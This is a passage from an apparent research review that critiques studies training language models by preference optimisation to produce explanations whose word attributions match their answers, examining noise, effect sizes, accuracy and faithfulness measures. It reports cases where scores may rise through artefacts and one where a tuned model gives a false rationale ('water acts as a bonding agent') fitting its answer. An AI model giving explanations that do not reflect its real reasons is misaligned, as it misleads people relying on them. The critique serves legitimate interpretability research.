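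The loss never reaches zero, however, so $\beta$ makes the gradient shrink as $\Delta$ grows but does not cap $\Delta$. If every pair had the right label and the model could learn them all, the loss would keep falling as long as $\Delta$ grew. The low learning rates and small number of updates also keep the model close to the original.

These calculations are less certain because Admoni and colleagues list a "score scale factor" of 10 without explaining it, and standard DPO has no such setting. If they only used it to rescale the Spearman scores before ranking them, it would change nothing. If they divided $\beta$ by it, the effective values would be between 0.5 and 0.9, much closer to normal practice.

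### Noise in the labels

Noise in the Spearman scores can mislabel a pair by making the less consistent explanation the chosen one. How often this happens depends on how much of the variance among the five scores reflects real differences in consistency. If the real differences and the noise are both normally distributed, and half of the variance is real, the highest-scoring explanation is actually less consistent than the lowest-scoring one about 8% of the time. This rises to about 22% if a fifth of the variance is real, and if none is, the labels are random. The repeat LIME test proposed earlier would show which case is closest.

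Random errors mostly weaken the training without misdirecting it. If a share $q$ of otherwise similar pairs has the wrong label, the loss for those pairs is lowest when

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $\beta=5$, this is 0.49 for $q=8\%$, 0.25 for $q=22\%$ and 0 for $q=50\%$. The formula assumes that the model learns patterns common to many pairs. A model that memorised individual pairs could also fit the wrong labels, and 10 passes through the same data make some memorisation possible.

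A large $\beta$ makes wrong labels more disruptive in one respect. Suppose the model has learned a correct pattern, so that $\Delta$ is 0.3 for correctly labelled pairs and −0.3 for wrongly labelled ones. With $\beta=5$, each wrongly labelled pair gets about 4.5 times the gradient weight of a correctly labelled one, whereas with $\beta=0.1$ the weights are almost equal.

Systematic errors would be worse than random ones because they don't average out. If an attribution method gave longer explanations lower scores regardless of their real consistency, DPO would teach the model to write shorter ones. Such a bias is plausible because every output token adds to the SLP that the attributions explain. Comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected texts would be a simple first check.

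Admoni and colleagues keep pairs no matter how close their scores are. Zhao and Daumé were more selective. For each hotel or product review that a model had classified as truthful or deceptive, they sampled 80 explanations and formed eight pairs, each with one explanation from the top 10% of scores and one from the bottom 10%. For hotel reviews, they also required one score to be above zero and the other below, which left 2,796 to 4,083 of a possible 7,680 pairs per model. For product reviews, they dropped this requirement because many explanations of "deceptive" verdicts had low scores, but they narrowed the bands to 5%.

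Wider gaps should mean fewer wrong labels for the same amount of noise. Zhao and Daumé could score 80 candidates because their score needs only the model's probabilities for the two possible verdicts. With LIME, 80 candidates would take 40,000 scorings per question. Dropping the pairs with the smallest gaps would improve the central study with less computation, as would running LIME again on the best and worst explanations and keeping only the pairs whose order stays the same.

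### Labels that go out of date

A preference label based on attributions describes the model it was computed from. It records how strongly that model's probabilities for two texts depended on the words of the question. Training changes those probabilities, so the label can become outdated, whereas a person's preference between two summaries still holds after the model has changed. The derivation of DPO assumes a fixed reward for each text. Training therefore favours explanations that would have scored well under the original model, and these may not score well under the trained one.

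The DPO loss does not include the attributions, so it never directly trains the model to rely on the same words for its answer and its explanation. It makes some texts more likely and others less likely. This can raise consistency if high-scoring explanations share a feature that the model can learn to reproduce, such as restating the decisive part of the question. Training might also change how the model's probabilities depend on the question, but the loss does not push that change in any particular direction.

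One argument for a large $\beta$ is that it keeps the model close to its starting point, so the labels should go out of date more slowly. This protection is incomplete because DPO compares the model with its reference only on intact prompts. LIME's attributions come from prompts with some tokens hidden, and the model's behaviour on those could shift more.

Admoni and colleagues compute the attributions once, before training. They acknowledge that this offline method achieves only approximate self-consistency, because the tuned model differs from the one that gave the original answers. An online method would recompute the attributions as the model changed, but they rejected this because of the computation needed at every step and because learning might become unstable. Each update would alter the labels used for the next, so an explanation could be chosen in one epoch and rejected in another.

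Recomputing the attribution vectors during training would be slow but feasible. Admoni and colleagues report about a minute of LIME per example, apparently for all six vectors. At that rate, recomputing them for every ECQA question in each of 10 epochs would take about 1,270 GPU-hours, or 53 days on one GPU and a week on eight. A fully online method would also need time to generate new explanations. Refreshing the labels once, halfway through training, would take about five days on one GPU.

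Measuring how quickly the labels become outdated would take even less compute. After training, one could recompute the attributions for a few hundred of the original pairs and count how many had changed order. LIG would suit this test better than LIME, because LIME's sampling noise would reverse some pairs even if the model had not changed.

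## What the training gained and what it cost

Training on attribution-based preferences raised the 8B model's average Spearman score by two to three points on a scale from −100 to 100. The 3B model gained less, or gained only under some conditions. Training produces a second model, so evaluators have to decide whether the new explanations should agree with the original model's answers or the trained model's.

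### Three ways to pair the models

Admoni and colleagues label each test setting with two letters, the first for the model that answers and the second for the model that explains. B is the base (original) model and T is the tuned one.

- B–B: the original model does both, which gives the score before training.
- B–T: the original model answers and the tuned model explains that answer. The answer's attribution vector comes from the original model and the explanation's from the tuned one.
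- T–T: the tuned model does both.

Strictly speaking, only B–B and T–T measure a model's consistency with itself. But B–T is practical, because the tuned model is the original plus a small LoRA adapter, which a developer could switch on once the answer is complete. The original model would still give every answer, so accuracy could not change.

The table shows how the LIME scores, multiplied by 100, changed from B–B to B–T on questions held out from training. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much an average would typically vary with a different sample of questions. They are between 0.3 and 0.5 for the worst and best explanations.

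| | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8B | 5.00 → 7.20 | 18.22 ± 0.23 → 20.22 ± 0.23 | 31.30 → 32.86 |
| ECQA, 3B | 10.04 → 10.50 | 22.52 ± 0.26 → 22.65 ± 0.27 | 35.02 → 34.81 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B | −1.90 → 1.84 | 12.01 ± 0.35 → 15.01 ± 0.38 | 25.72 → 28.38 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B | 7.97 → 8.99 | 20.72 ± 0.39 → 21.53 ± 0.39 | 33.14 → 34.19 |

In the T–T setting, the means on ECQA were 20.58 for the 8B model and 24.71 for the 3B model.

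### How large the gains are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two averages. For the 8B model on ECQA it is

$$\sqrt{0.23^2+0.23^2}\approx 0.33$$

The gain of 2.00 is six times as large, so the choice of test questions can't explain it. The 8B model's gain on ARC-Easy is almost as secure. The 3B model's gain in B–T is about 1.5 standard errors on ARC-Easy and a third of one on ECQA. The formula overstates the standard error here because it treats the two averages as independent, although both models answered the same questions. But it also leaves out the randomness of training. Each tuned model comes from a single run, and a second run might have gained more or less.

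The increase in Spearman score from 0.182 to 0.202 is small, even if it is reliable. If the attributions are roughly normally distributed, the answer and the explanation rank a random pair of tokens in the same order about 56.1% of the time at the lower score and 56.8% at the higher one, compared with 50% by chance.

Percentages make the gains look larger. The two points on ECQA are an 11% improvement in the mean, and 2.2 points are a 44% improvement in the worst score, because that score started closer to zero. For the 8B model's worst explanations on ARC-Easy, Admoni and colleagues report a gain of 96.8%. That score rose by 3.74 points, from −1.90 to 1.84, which still indicates almost no correlation. The usual formula divides the change by the starting value, which gives 3.74/(−1.90), or −197%, a meaningless result because the score crossed zero. The reported 96.8% is 1.84/1.90, and by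 that method a rise from −1.90 to 0 would count as no improvement.

The same caution applies to cosine similarity. The largest reported gain, 17.1%, is for the 3B model's worst explanations on ECQA, whose score rose from 1.11 to 1.30. The 8B model's mean cosine rose from 8.05 to 8.10 on ECQA and from 14.17 to 14.31 on ARC-Easy. Admoni and colleagues took such changes as a sign that training on ranks also aligns the sizes of the attributions. The changes are too small to show much, though there was also little room for improvement, since before training even the best of five explanations averaged only 8.53 on ECQA.

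### Which half of the model changed

For the 8B model, most of the gain comes from tuning the explainer. On ECQA, this adds 2.00 of the 2.36 points, and tuning the answerer as well adds the other 0.36. On ARC-Easy, tuning the explainer alone is enough to produce the gain. For the 3B model on ECQA, however, tuning the explainer alone adds only 0.13 points, and tuning the answerer as well adds the other 2.06.

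This is odd, because the training pairs contained explanations but no alternative answers. Training may have changed how the 3B model processes questions in general, including how it reacts to the padding that LIME inserts. Both attribution vectors would then shift in the same way and agree better, even if the explanations were no better suited to the answers. Alternatively, the explanations may have improved, but B–T hides this by comparing vectors from two different networks. The 3B model was trained on ECQA with more than twice the learning rate of the 8B model, so its weights may have moved further from the original.

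One could distinguish between these possibilities without new training by giving the tuned 3B model the original model's answers and explanations and computing both sets of attributions with the tuned weights. If the old texts also scored about 24.7, the gain would come from the changed weights, and users would be reading explanations no better than before. At a minute of LIME per question, the roughly 1,090 test questions would take about 18 hours on one GPU.

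### Training compared with choosing the best of five

A simpler way to get a higher score is to have the untrained model write five explanations and keep the one that scores best. On ECQA, the 8B model's best explanations average 31.30, which is 13.08 points above its mean. Training gained 2.00 or 2.36 points, depending on the setting.

The comparison overstates the gain from selection, because the highest of five noisy scores is high partly by chance. If LIME scored the selected explanations again, the part of the gain due to chance would disappear on average. Suppose a share $s$ of the variance among the five scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise, both normally distributed. The average gain from selection would then be $13.08s$ points, which is 6.5 if half of the variance is real and 2.6 if a fifth is. Selection does better than training in the B–T setting if $s$ is above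 15%.

The gain from training does not have this bias, since it is an average over all five of the tuned model's explanations, with none picked by score. The gain also gives some indirect evidence that the Spearman differences among an answer's five explanations are not pure chance. If they were, the preference labels would be random, and training on them should not have raised the 8B model's score by six standard errors. The labels therefore probably contain some information, though not necessarily about consistency, because a feature such as length could affect the scores and be easy to learn. Any training on these texts might also have raised the score. A control run that swapped the chosen and rejected texts at random would test this.

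Selection needs about a minute of LIME for every new question, while a tuned model writes its explanation at the normal speed. Someone could also use both methods. On ECQA, the best of five explanations from the tuned 8B model averages 32.86, which is 1.56 points more than selection alone.

Admoni and colleagues emphasise that training helps the weakest explanations most. In the table, the worst scores rise only slightly more than the best ones in three of the four rows, and for the 8B model the whole range moves up. A tuned model would also show a higher worst score and a lower best one if its five explanations were more alike, and the 3B model shows this pattern on ECQA.

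### Supervised fine-tuning on the same texts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts, with no rejected texts for comparison. Admoni and colleagues ran it on the explanations that DPO had used as the chosen ones, with the same LoRA configuration, number of epochs, batch size and optimiser. The mean Spearman score in the T–T setting fell to 10.68, which is lower than the untrained average for either model on any of the four datasets. Admoni and colleagues write in their abstract that SFT "fails to achieve comparable gains", which understates the drop.

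They conclude that the contrast between a better and a worse explanation is essential, which is a good reason to expect SFT not to help. The best and worst explanations of an answer share much of their wording, so a model trained only on the best one cannot learn which parts earned the high score. But the missing contrast alone would leave the score about the same, so something else must have made it fall.

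The most likely cause is that SFT also has no reference model to keep it close to the original, as DPO does with a large $\beta$, and it keeps raising the probability of the same texts through all ten epochs. A model that has partly memorised its explanations might predict each word mainly from the words before it, leaving the question's words with little influence to rank. This is speculation, but stopping SFT early or adding a penalty for moving away from the original model would test it. Training on the rejected texts would be even more informative, because if that lowered the score just as much, the damage would come from SFT itself and not from the lack of a contrast.

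Zhao and Daumé also found that DPO produced more consistent explanations than SFT, by 1.8 to 6.6 points on their own measure. However, their SFT models, which were the starting point for DPO, had been trained to classify reviews as truthful or deceptive and had never trained on the high-scoring explanations. The comparison therefore does not test whether DPO's contrast between high- and low-scoring explanations is necessary.

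### New datasets

Admoni and colleagues also tested the tuned models on CODAH and ARC-Challenge, which played no part in training. These are the mean Spearman scores from the first version of the study, apparently in the B–T setting:

| Test questions | Model | Untrained | Trained on ECQA | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODAH | 8B | 19.46 ± 0.48 | 21.58 ± 0.49 | 21.71 ± 0.50 |
| CODAH | 3B | 17.95 ± 0.57 | 19.41 ± 0.54 | 18.13 ± 0.57 |
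| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 11.81 ± 0.45 | 13.60 ± 0.49 | 13.87 ± 0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3B | 19.51 ± 0.62 | 19.83 ± 0.62 | 19.83 ± 0.69 |

The 8B model gained about two points in every case, which is nearly as much as on the datasets it trained on. Each of these gains is around three standard errors. Going from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge is a small step, since both consist of school science questions, but the model gained just as much going from ARC-Easy to the commonsense questions of CODAH. For the 3B model, only the gain from ECQA to CODAH comes close to two standard errors. (Anyone quoting the percentages should check the table in the later version. Its text credits a transfer gain of 13.9% to training on ARC-Easy, while the table lists the gain under ECQA.)

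So the 8B model learned something that applies beyond the subject matter of one dataset. The optimistic interpretation is that it may have learned to write explanations that stay closer to the question. But all four datasets also use the same prompt, with an instruction to choose the most plausible answer and the same lettered options. The words of the instruction are not on the list of excluded tokens, so they presumably count towards the Spearman score. Ranking those words more consistently would raise the score on any dataset in this format without explaining why the model chose an answer. Recomputing the scores without the instruction would show how much of the gain remains. The gains carry over much less well to a different attribution method, which is a more serious limit.

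### The effect on accuracy

The abstract also says that training did not degrade accuracy. On the datasets used for training, accuracy changed by at most 1.5%. Admoni and colleagues then tested all eight tuned models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Compared with the original model, the tuned models answered between one fewer and seven more questions correctly, a change of −0.13 to +0.85 percentage points. The researchers suggest that better alignment "may even reinforce truthful reasoning". Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gain of seven questions is no evidence of that, but the results do make a large general loss of accuracy unlikely.

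Accuracy on the new datasets is less reassuring. After training on ECQA, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 81.29% to 77.70% on CODAH and from 76.15% to 73.85% on ARC-Challenge. Each test set is a tenth of its dataset, about 278 questions for CODAH and 260 for ARC-Challenge, so the drops amount to ten fewer correct answers on CODAH and six fewer on ARC-Challenge.

Miller gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions as

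$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The original model's standard error is 2.3 points on CODAH and 2.6 on ARC-Challenge. The original and tuned models answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the comparison more precise than if they had answered separate sets. With separate sets, the standard errors of the differences would be 3.4 and 3.8 points, and neither fall would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about equal to that of a single model. By this rule, the fall is 1.5 standard errors on CODAH and 0.9 on ARC-Challenge. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 1.0 on CODAH, and from a loss of 7.5 to a gain of 2.9 on ARC-Challenge. Bowyer, Aitchison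 and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars are usually too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The rule may not fit a model and its lightly tuned copy, which should agree more often than two unrelated models. The strength of the evidence for a real drop depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The table shows three ways to get a net loss of ten correct answers on CODAH, with the probability of a split at least as uneven if each change were equally likely to help or hurt.

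| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 25 | 15 | 15% |

Wang's rule corresponds to about 43 changed answers, close to the last row. If training changed only 10 or 20, the loss is probably real. Admoni and colleagues could count the changes from their stored answers, but they report only the totals. The untuned 8B model's accuracy on ECQA already differed by about three points between the LIME and LIG results, which is some reason to expect many changes. The two falls are also among eight such comparisons for LIME alone, and one result as bad as the CODAH one would not be surprising among eight.

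The data therefore don't show whether training harmed the model's performance. They are compatible with a loss of a few points on unfamiliar questions. A better test would use the probability that the model gives to the right option instead of a single written answer. In one of Miller's examples, this removes two thirds of the variance, which improves precision as much as tripling the number of questions.

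The risk is avoidable with the 8B model. If the original model answers and the tuned one only explains, accuracy stays the same and 2.00 of the 2.36 points gained on ECQA remain. With the 3B model, this arrangement would lose nearly all of the gain on ECQA.

### What readers would notice

A model could raise its score by writing explanations that people can't follow, so Admoni and colleagues asked three graduate students to rate 80 explanations, half from original models and half from tuned ones. The students judged 98.8% of the original explanations and all of the tuned ones to be fluent. On a plausibility scale from 1 to 3, the original explanations averaged 2.92 and the tuned ones 2.88.

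The ratings are enough to show that training did not ruin the text, but not much more, because nearly every explanation got the top rating. Across 120 ratings each, the original explanations fell about 10 points short of a perfect total and the tuned ones about 14. The instructions also told the students to ignore outside knowledge and the other options, which made faults harder to find. The ratings still fit the concern behind this research, because the students found the original models' explanations almost perfectly plausible even though explanations from those models generally correlate only weakly with the answers.

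Admoni and colleagues give one example of visible improvement. The 3B model chose "Mexico" for an ECQA question, and the words "Colorado", "two", "states" and "Mexico" influenced this choice most. The original model's worst explanation refers to a border with Chihuahua, a Mexican state, which the answer's attributions did not support. The tuned model's worst explanation instead mentions Colorado's distance from Mexico.

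The new explanation is better, but perhaps mainly because it avoids a geographical mistake (Colorado does not border Chihuahua). A reader would prefer it without knowing anything about attributions. The example is also not typical, since the average score of the worst explanations for this model and dataset rose by only 0.46 points in B–T, about one standard error.

### A second model family

To check that the method works beyond Llama, Admoni and colleagues repeated the ECQA experiment with Qwen2.5-7B:

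| Spearman score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of five | 10.83 | 10.87 |
| Median | 24.16 | 23.24 |
| Best of five | 36.98 | 37.02 |

They write that Qwen's results follow the same trends as Llama's, with the most reliable gains among the weakest explanations. The table doesn't support this. The worst score rose by only 0.04, while the standard errors for the Llama models on the same dataset were about 0.3. The median fell by 0.93, which is about two standard errors of the difference if Qwen's errors are similar. Cosine similarity rose for the worst, median and best explanations, but by at most 0.13 points. On the measure it was meant to improve, the training had no clear effect on Qwen's worst and best explanations and may have harmed the typical one.

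This failure may come from the settings rather than the method, since the Qwen run reused the $\beta$ and learning rate from the Llama experiments. Tuning them for Qwen might produce a gain like the 8B Llama's. For now, the evidence that this training raises self-consistency comes from two models of one family, and is clearest for the larger one.

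## Whether a higher score means a more faithful explanation

LIME and LIG both try to estimate how much each word of a question influenced a text, so if training made explanations more faithful, the improvement should appear under both attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues tested this by scoring their LIG-trained models with LIME. The table shows mean Spearman scores, multiplied by 100, before and after training. The tuned model wrote both the answers and the explanations scored in the LIG column, and apparently those in the LIME column too.

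| Trained and tested on | Scored with LIG | Scored with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8B | 42.52 → 43.66 | 17.68 → 17.73 |
| ECQA, 3B | 36.72 → 41.90 | 19.36 → 19.23 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B | 45.55 → 47.09 | 13.65 → 13.51 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B | 43.15 → 46.24 | 17.30 → 17.45 |

The 3B model on ECQA is the clearest case. Training raised its LIG score by 5.2 points, while its LIME score fell by 0.1.

The LIME scores seem to come from only 250 questions per dataset, since all the accuracies listed with them are multiples of 0.4%. Each change therefore has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is too large to rule out a modest gain in any single row. The researchers also tested every model on the dataset it had not trained on, and the eight changes in all average −0.03 points, with a standard error of about 0.3. Models trained on LIME itself gained 2.2 to 2.9 points on LIME in the T–T setting, so training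 on LIG probably raised LIME scores by less than a quarter as much.

Admoni and colleagues write that they also scored LIME-trained models with LIG and used Kernel SHAP as a further check, but their appendix gives figures only for LIG-trained models scored with LIME.

### Rankings that agree no more than chance

The paper also compared how LIME and LIG ranked the five explanations of each answer, using 10,880 ECQA questions. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and the figure for the top three was about 60%. The paper calls this "moderate agreement".

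Random rankings would give the same figures. If two methods each ranked five explanations at random, they would rank the same explanation first one time in five. Each explanation in one method's top three would have a 3/5 chance of being in the other's top three, so the two lists would share 0.6 of their members on average.

The paper doesn't define its top-three figure any further. It might be how often the item one method ranks first appears in the other's top three, but chance would also give 3/5 for that. If it were the share of questions with identical top threes, 0.6 would be far above the chance rate of one in ten, but we would then expect the two methods to rank the same item first more than a fifth of the time.

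Because of rounding, there may still be a little real agreement between the LIME and LIG scores of an answer's explanations. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a match rate of 0.25 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.14. Preference labels based on LIG are then close to random when judged by LIME, and training on random labels should not raise a LIME score, so the failure to transfer is unsurprising.

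Admoni and colleagues conclude that self-consistency has several dimensions and that each attribution method measures a different kind of importance. They advise people to choose the method whose assumptions suit their purpose. This advice is hard to follow for someone who only wants to know whether "windy" was the reason for an answer. Such a person has no view on which baseline to use, and the two methods will usually lead to different explanations.

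Noise in LIME could also explain its disagreement with LIG, but only if the noise were extreme. If both methods measured the same property, LIG measured it perfectly, and only a fifth of the variance in LIME's scores reflected it, they would still agree on the best explanation nearly 40% of the time. So either the methods measure different things, or the scores from at least one of them contain almost no information about which explanation is better.

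Another possibility is that the two methods scored different explanations. The researchers ran them on different software implementations of the 8B model. The model's accuracy on ECQA is 71.1% in the LIME part of the bank and 66.5% in the LIG part, so the answers differ for at least 4.6% of the questions. If the researchers also sampled the explanations separately, the third explanation in one part would not be the same text as the third in the other, and the rankings would agree at chance level whatever the methods measured. The paper describes the explanations as the same set, so the researchers may have matched the texts first, which anyone with the data could check. The transfer test doesn't depend on this, because the researchers scored each tuned model afresh.

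### The argument from cosine similarity

Admoni and colleagues argue that training did not exploit quirks of a particular attribution method. They trained only on Spearman scores, yet cosine similarity also rose, by up to 92.8%. They reason that exploiting the noise in one method would have lowered cosine similarity, which training did not target.

This argument is weak because cosine similarity is not an independent measurement. Both scores summarise the same two attribution vectors, so anything that makes the vectors more alike can raise both. In the invented example below, "wind" and "boat" belong to a question, and "plausible" and "answer" belong to the instruction that accompanies every question. Training makes both of the model's outputs more sensitive to the instruction and changes nothing else.

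| | "wind" | "boat" | "plausible" | "answer" | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, before | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Explanation, before | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Answer, after | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 | | |
| Explanation, after | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.8 |

The answer still depends more on "wind" and the explanation still depends more on "boat", exactly as before, but both scores have risen sharply.

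Something like this may have happened in the study. The 8B model's mean cosine similarity on ECQA was 8.05 before training, 8.10 when the tuned model explained the original model's answers, and 9.72 when the tuned model also gave the answers. The tuned model wrote the explanations in the last two cases, so better explanations can hardly account for most of the rise. A change in how the tuned model reacts to hidden words could account for it, because that model supplies both vectors in the T–T setting. The 92.8% increase follows the same pattern. It is for the 3B model's worst explanations, whose score rose from 1.11 to 1.30 when only the explainer was tuned and to 2.14 when the tuned model also gave the answers.

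The LIME scores of the LIG-trained models are a stronger test because they use vectors that played no part in training, and cosine similarity did not clearly rise there either. On ECQA it went from 9.57 to 9.24 for the 8B model and from 0.33 to 0.46 for the 3B model, with standard errors of about 0.3. On ARC-Easy it fell slightly for both models. The rise in cosine similarity could therefore be an artefact, though these results don't prove that it is.

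### Whether a faithful explanation needs matching attributions

Mayne and colleagues note that comparing attributions, as CC-SHAP does, assumes that the attributions for the answer and the explanation will match when the explanation is faithful. This assumption is doubtful even if the attributions are perfect, because an attribution vector describes what makes a text likely, not what the text claims.

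A good explanation often discusses options that the model rejected. In the sailing question from the bank, the model chose "windy", and one of the distracting phrases was "calm seas". Suppose an accurate explanation says that wind fills the sails, and adds that a boat would not move on calm seas. The phrase "calm seas" in the prompt makes this explanation much more likely. But the same phrase may have made the answer less likely, since it offered the model something else to choose. These are invented attributions for that case:

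| | "windy" | "sails" | "boat" | "calm seas" | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | |
| Explanation of the choice only | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation that also rejects "calm seas" | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The fuller explanation scores much lower, although it is no less accurate. Training on such pairs would teach a model to stop mentioning the alternatives, which readers often want to know about.

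The vectors can also differ because the second prompt repeats the selected answer. To answer the first prompt, the model has to copy an option, so hiding the word "windy" in option D has a large effect. In the second prompt, hiding "windy" in the list of options may hardly affect the explanation if the repeated answer stays visible, because the word still appears further down.

Matching attributions don't guarantee a faithful explanation either. The sentence "I picked this option at random, and the wind had nothing to do with it" depends heavily on the word "wind" in the question. If the model did base its answer on the wind, this false denial could score as well as an honest account. Models presumably don't write such sentences often, and in ordinary explanations a match may still be some evidence of faithfulness. But explanations of multiple-choice answers often discuss the rejected options,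 and asking the model to "explain briefly" only partly discourages this.

Better attributions would not remove this objection. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses activation patching to estimate causes inside the model, partly to avoid drawing conclusions from unnatural inputs. It still counts an explanation as faithful when the causal attributions for the explanation and the answer agree. Its method could show whether the LIME and LIG results are artefacts of damaged prompts, but not whether such agreement shows that an explanation is faithful.

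### Training on one measure and testing on others

Other standards of faithfulness make different assumptions, so they may not rise and fall with an attribution score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used preference training to test this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, which is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The paper is about chains of thought, so it is only indirect evidence about post-hoc explanations.

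They used Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). For each question they sampled 40 chains of thought and scored them with one measure of faithfulness. The highest- and lowest-scoring chains became a preference pair for DPO, and the highest-scoring chain alone served for supervised fine-tuning. They then scored the trained model with six measures:

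- Early Answering cuts the chain short and records how far the probability of the original answer falls.
- Filler Token does the same after replacing the chain with dots.
- Adding Mistake does it after inserting an error.
- Paraphrasing rewords the chain, which should leave the answer's probability unchanged.
- The parametric measure trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and counts the steps whose loss changes the answer.
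- CC-SHAP compares attributions for the answer and the chain.

They never trained on CC-SHAP, because it took five minutes per example. (The parametric measure took 20, and they did train on that.)

Training on one of the four measures that alter the chain also raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric measure raised the other four in 47 of 55 cases, excluding one Llama model that did badly. The four chain-altering measures improved together less often. Training on one raised another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected by chance. Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing seemed to conflict, since training on Adding Mistake worsened Paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. A plausible reason is that Adding Mistake rewards a model for changing its answer when its reasoning is altered, while Paraphrasing rewards it for keeping the same answer.

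CC-SHAP rose in 53 of 59 runs, the most encouraging result for attribution scores because none of the runs trained on them. The gains were small, though, averaging from under 0.01 to about 0.03 depending on the measure used for training. The largest single gain, 0.101 for Gemma on LogiQA, is probably a misprint, because it would raise the score from 0.909 to 1.010, above the maximum of 1. The starting scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.98, which left little room to improve. They were also far higher than the −0.27 to 0.26 that Parcalabescu and Frank found for post-hoc explanations, so it is hard to generalise from one setting to the other.

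The scores might have risen together for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. On OpenBookQA, accuracy improved in every run, by an average of 6.3 points with DPO and 7.8 with supervised fine-tuning, and in one run Qwen went from 79% to 99%. Training that changes a model this much could raise several scores by making its reasoning tidier. Training on randomly labelled pairs would show how much of the rise depends on using a faithfulness measure to label them.

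Some individual cases support this suspicion. In one, the question was which wheel would stop a car quicker. Before training, Qwen wrote that dry brake pads give the most friction, but chose the option with wet ones. After training, it still chose the wet pads, this time writing that water "acts as a bonding agent". This explanation is false, but it agrees with the answer, and the Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. We can't tell whether the model had relied on this claim all along or made it up to fit its choice.

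Sun and colleagues also examined eight chains whose scores had risen sharply on Adding Mistake but not on the other chain-altering measures. In all eight, training had mostly removed padding, which shortened them from 899 to 730 characters on average. Shorter reasoning may be easier to read, but it is not necessarily more faithful.

The researchers then combined training targets by adding the weight changes from two tuned models. For Llama on OpenBookQA, the Early Answering score was 0.12 before training, 0.15 after training on Early Answering and 0.17 after training on Filler Token. The combined model scored 0.38, but its Paraphrasing score was worse than the original model's. Combining the models took no further training, and a measure that can rise this much that way needs outside validation. The researchers say they don't claim to verify whether their measures are valid.

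In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, between 15% and 25% of the chains that a chain-altering measure ranked best were also ranked best by the parametric measure. If both measures ranked all 40 samples, chance agreement would be 2.5%. Two very different tests of faithfulness therefore agreed well above chance, whereas LIME and LIG, which are meant to estimate the same quantity, did not. An attribution score should agree at least this well with something else before we treat it as evidence of faithfulness.

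The reverse experiment would help most: training on attributions and testing with the other measures. The models from the central study would suit it, but they give their explanations after the answer, so cutting or corrupting the explanations cannot affect the answer. The experiment would therefore need tests designed for post-hoc explanations, such as the insertion test.

### Predicting what the model will do next

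Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps observers predict the model's answers to similar cases, a standard that doesn't depend on attributions or damaged text. The cases mostly come from tables of facts about real patients, employees or bank customers, and paired cases differ in at most two features. Across the 18 models, explanations gave 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in observers' predictions.

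Those figures look low partly because models answer inconsistently. By sampling answers repeatedly, the researchers found that even an observer who always knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement, while observers using its explanations achieved 36%. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the figures were 91% and 35%. So most of the shortfall comes from the explanations or from how observers use them.

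An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, even if it reveals nothing about the model that wrote it. Researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The replacements worked almost as well, achieving 28% to 33% of the possible improvement, depending on the family, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

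The advantage is some of the best evidence that explanations contain information specific to the model. Even Gemma 3 models had it, although they write no hidden reasoning to consult. But explanations borrowed from other models gave observers 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the predictive value must come from knowledge that capable models share, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease. An explanation can therefore have predictive value without describing how the model reached its answer.

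Although explanations helped on average, they led all five observers to the wrong prediction in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The benefit varied by subject, from 43% of the possible improvement for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, rather than that they hide social bias.

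Nobody seems to have tested whether explanations with higher attribution scores help observers predict a model's answers more accurately. One could sample five explanations for each patient or employee, score them with LIME, and give observers either the best or the worst. If the best ones gave no advantage, people would gain little from training on the scores, whatever the scores measure. The experiment would need thousands of cases, because a model's own explanations raise raw accuracy by only about one percentage point over borrowed ones, and the difference between two explanations by the same model may be even smaller.

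### Planting a known reason

The most direct check is to give a model a known reason for its answer and see which measures detect it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do this by editing what models believe. For example, they edit one copy of a model to believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another to believe that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

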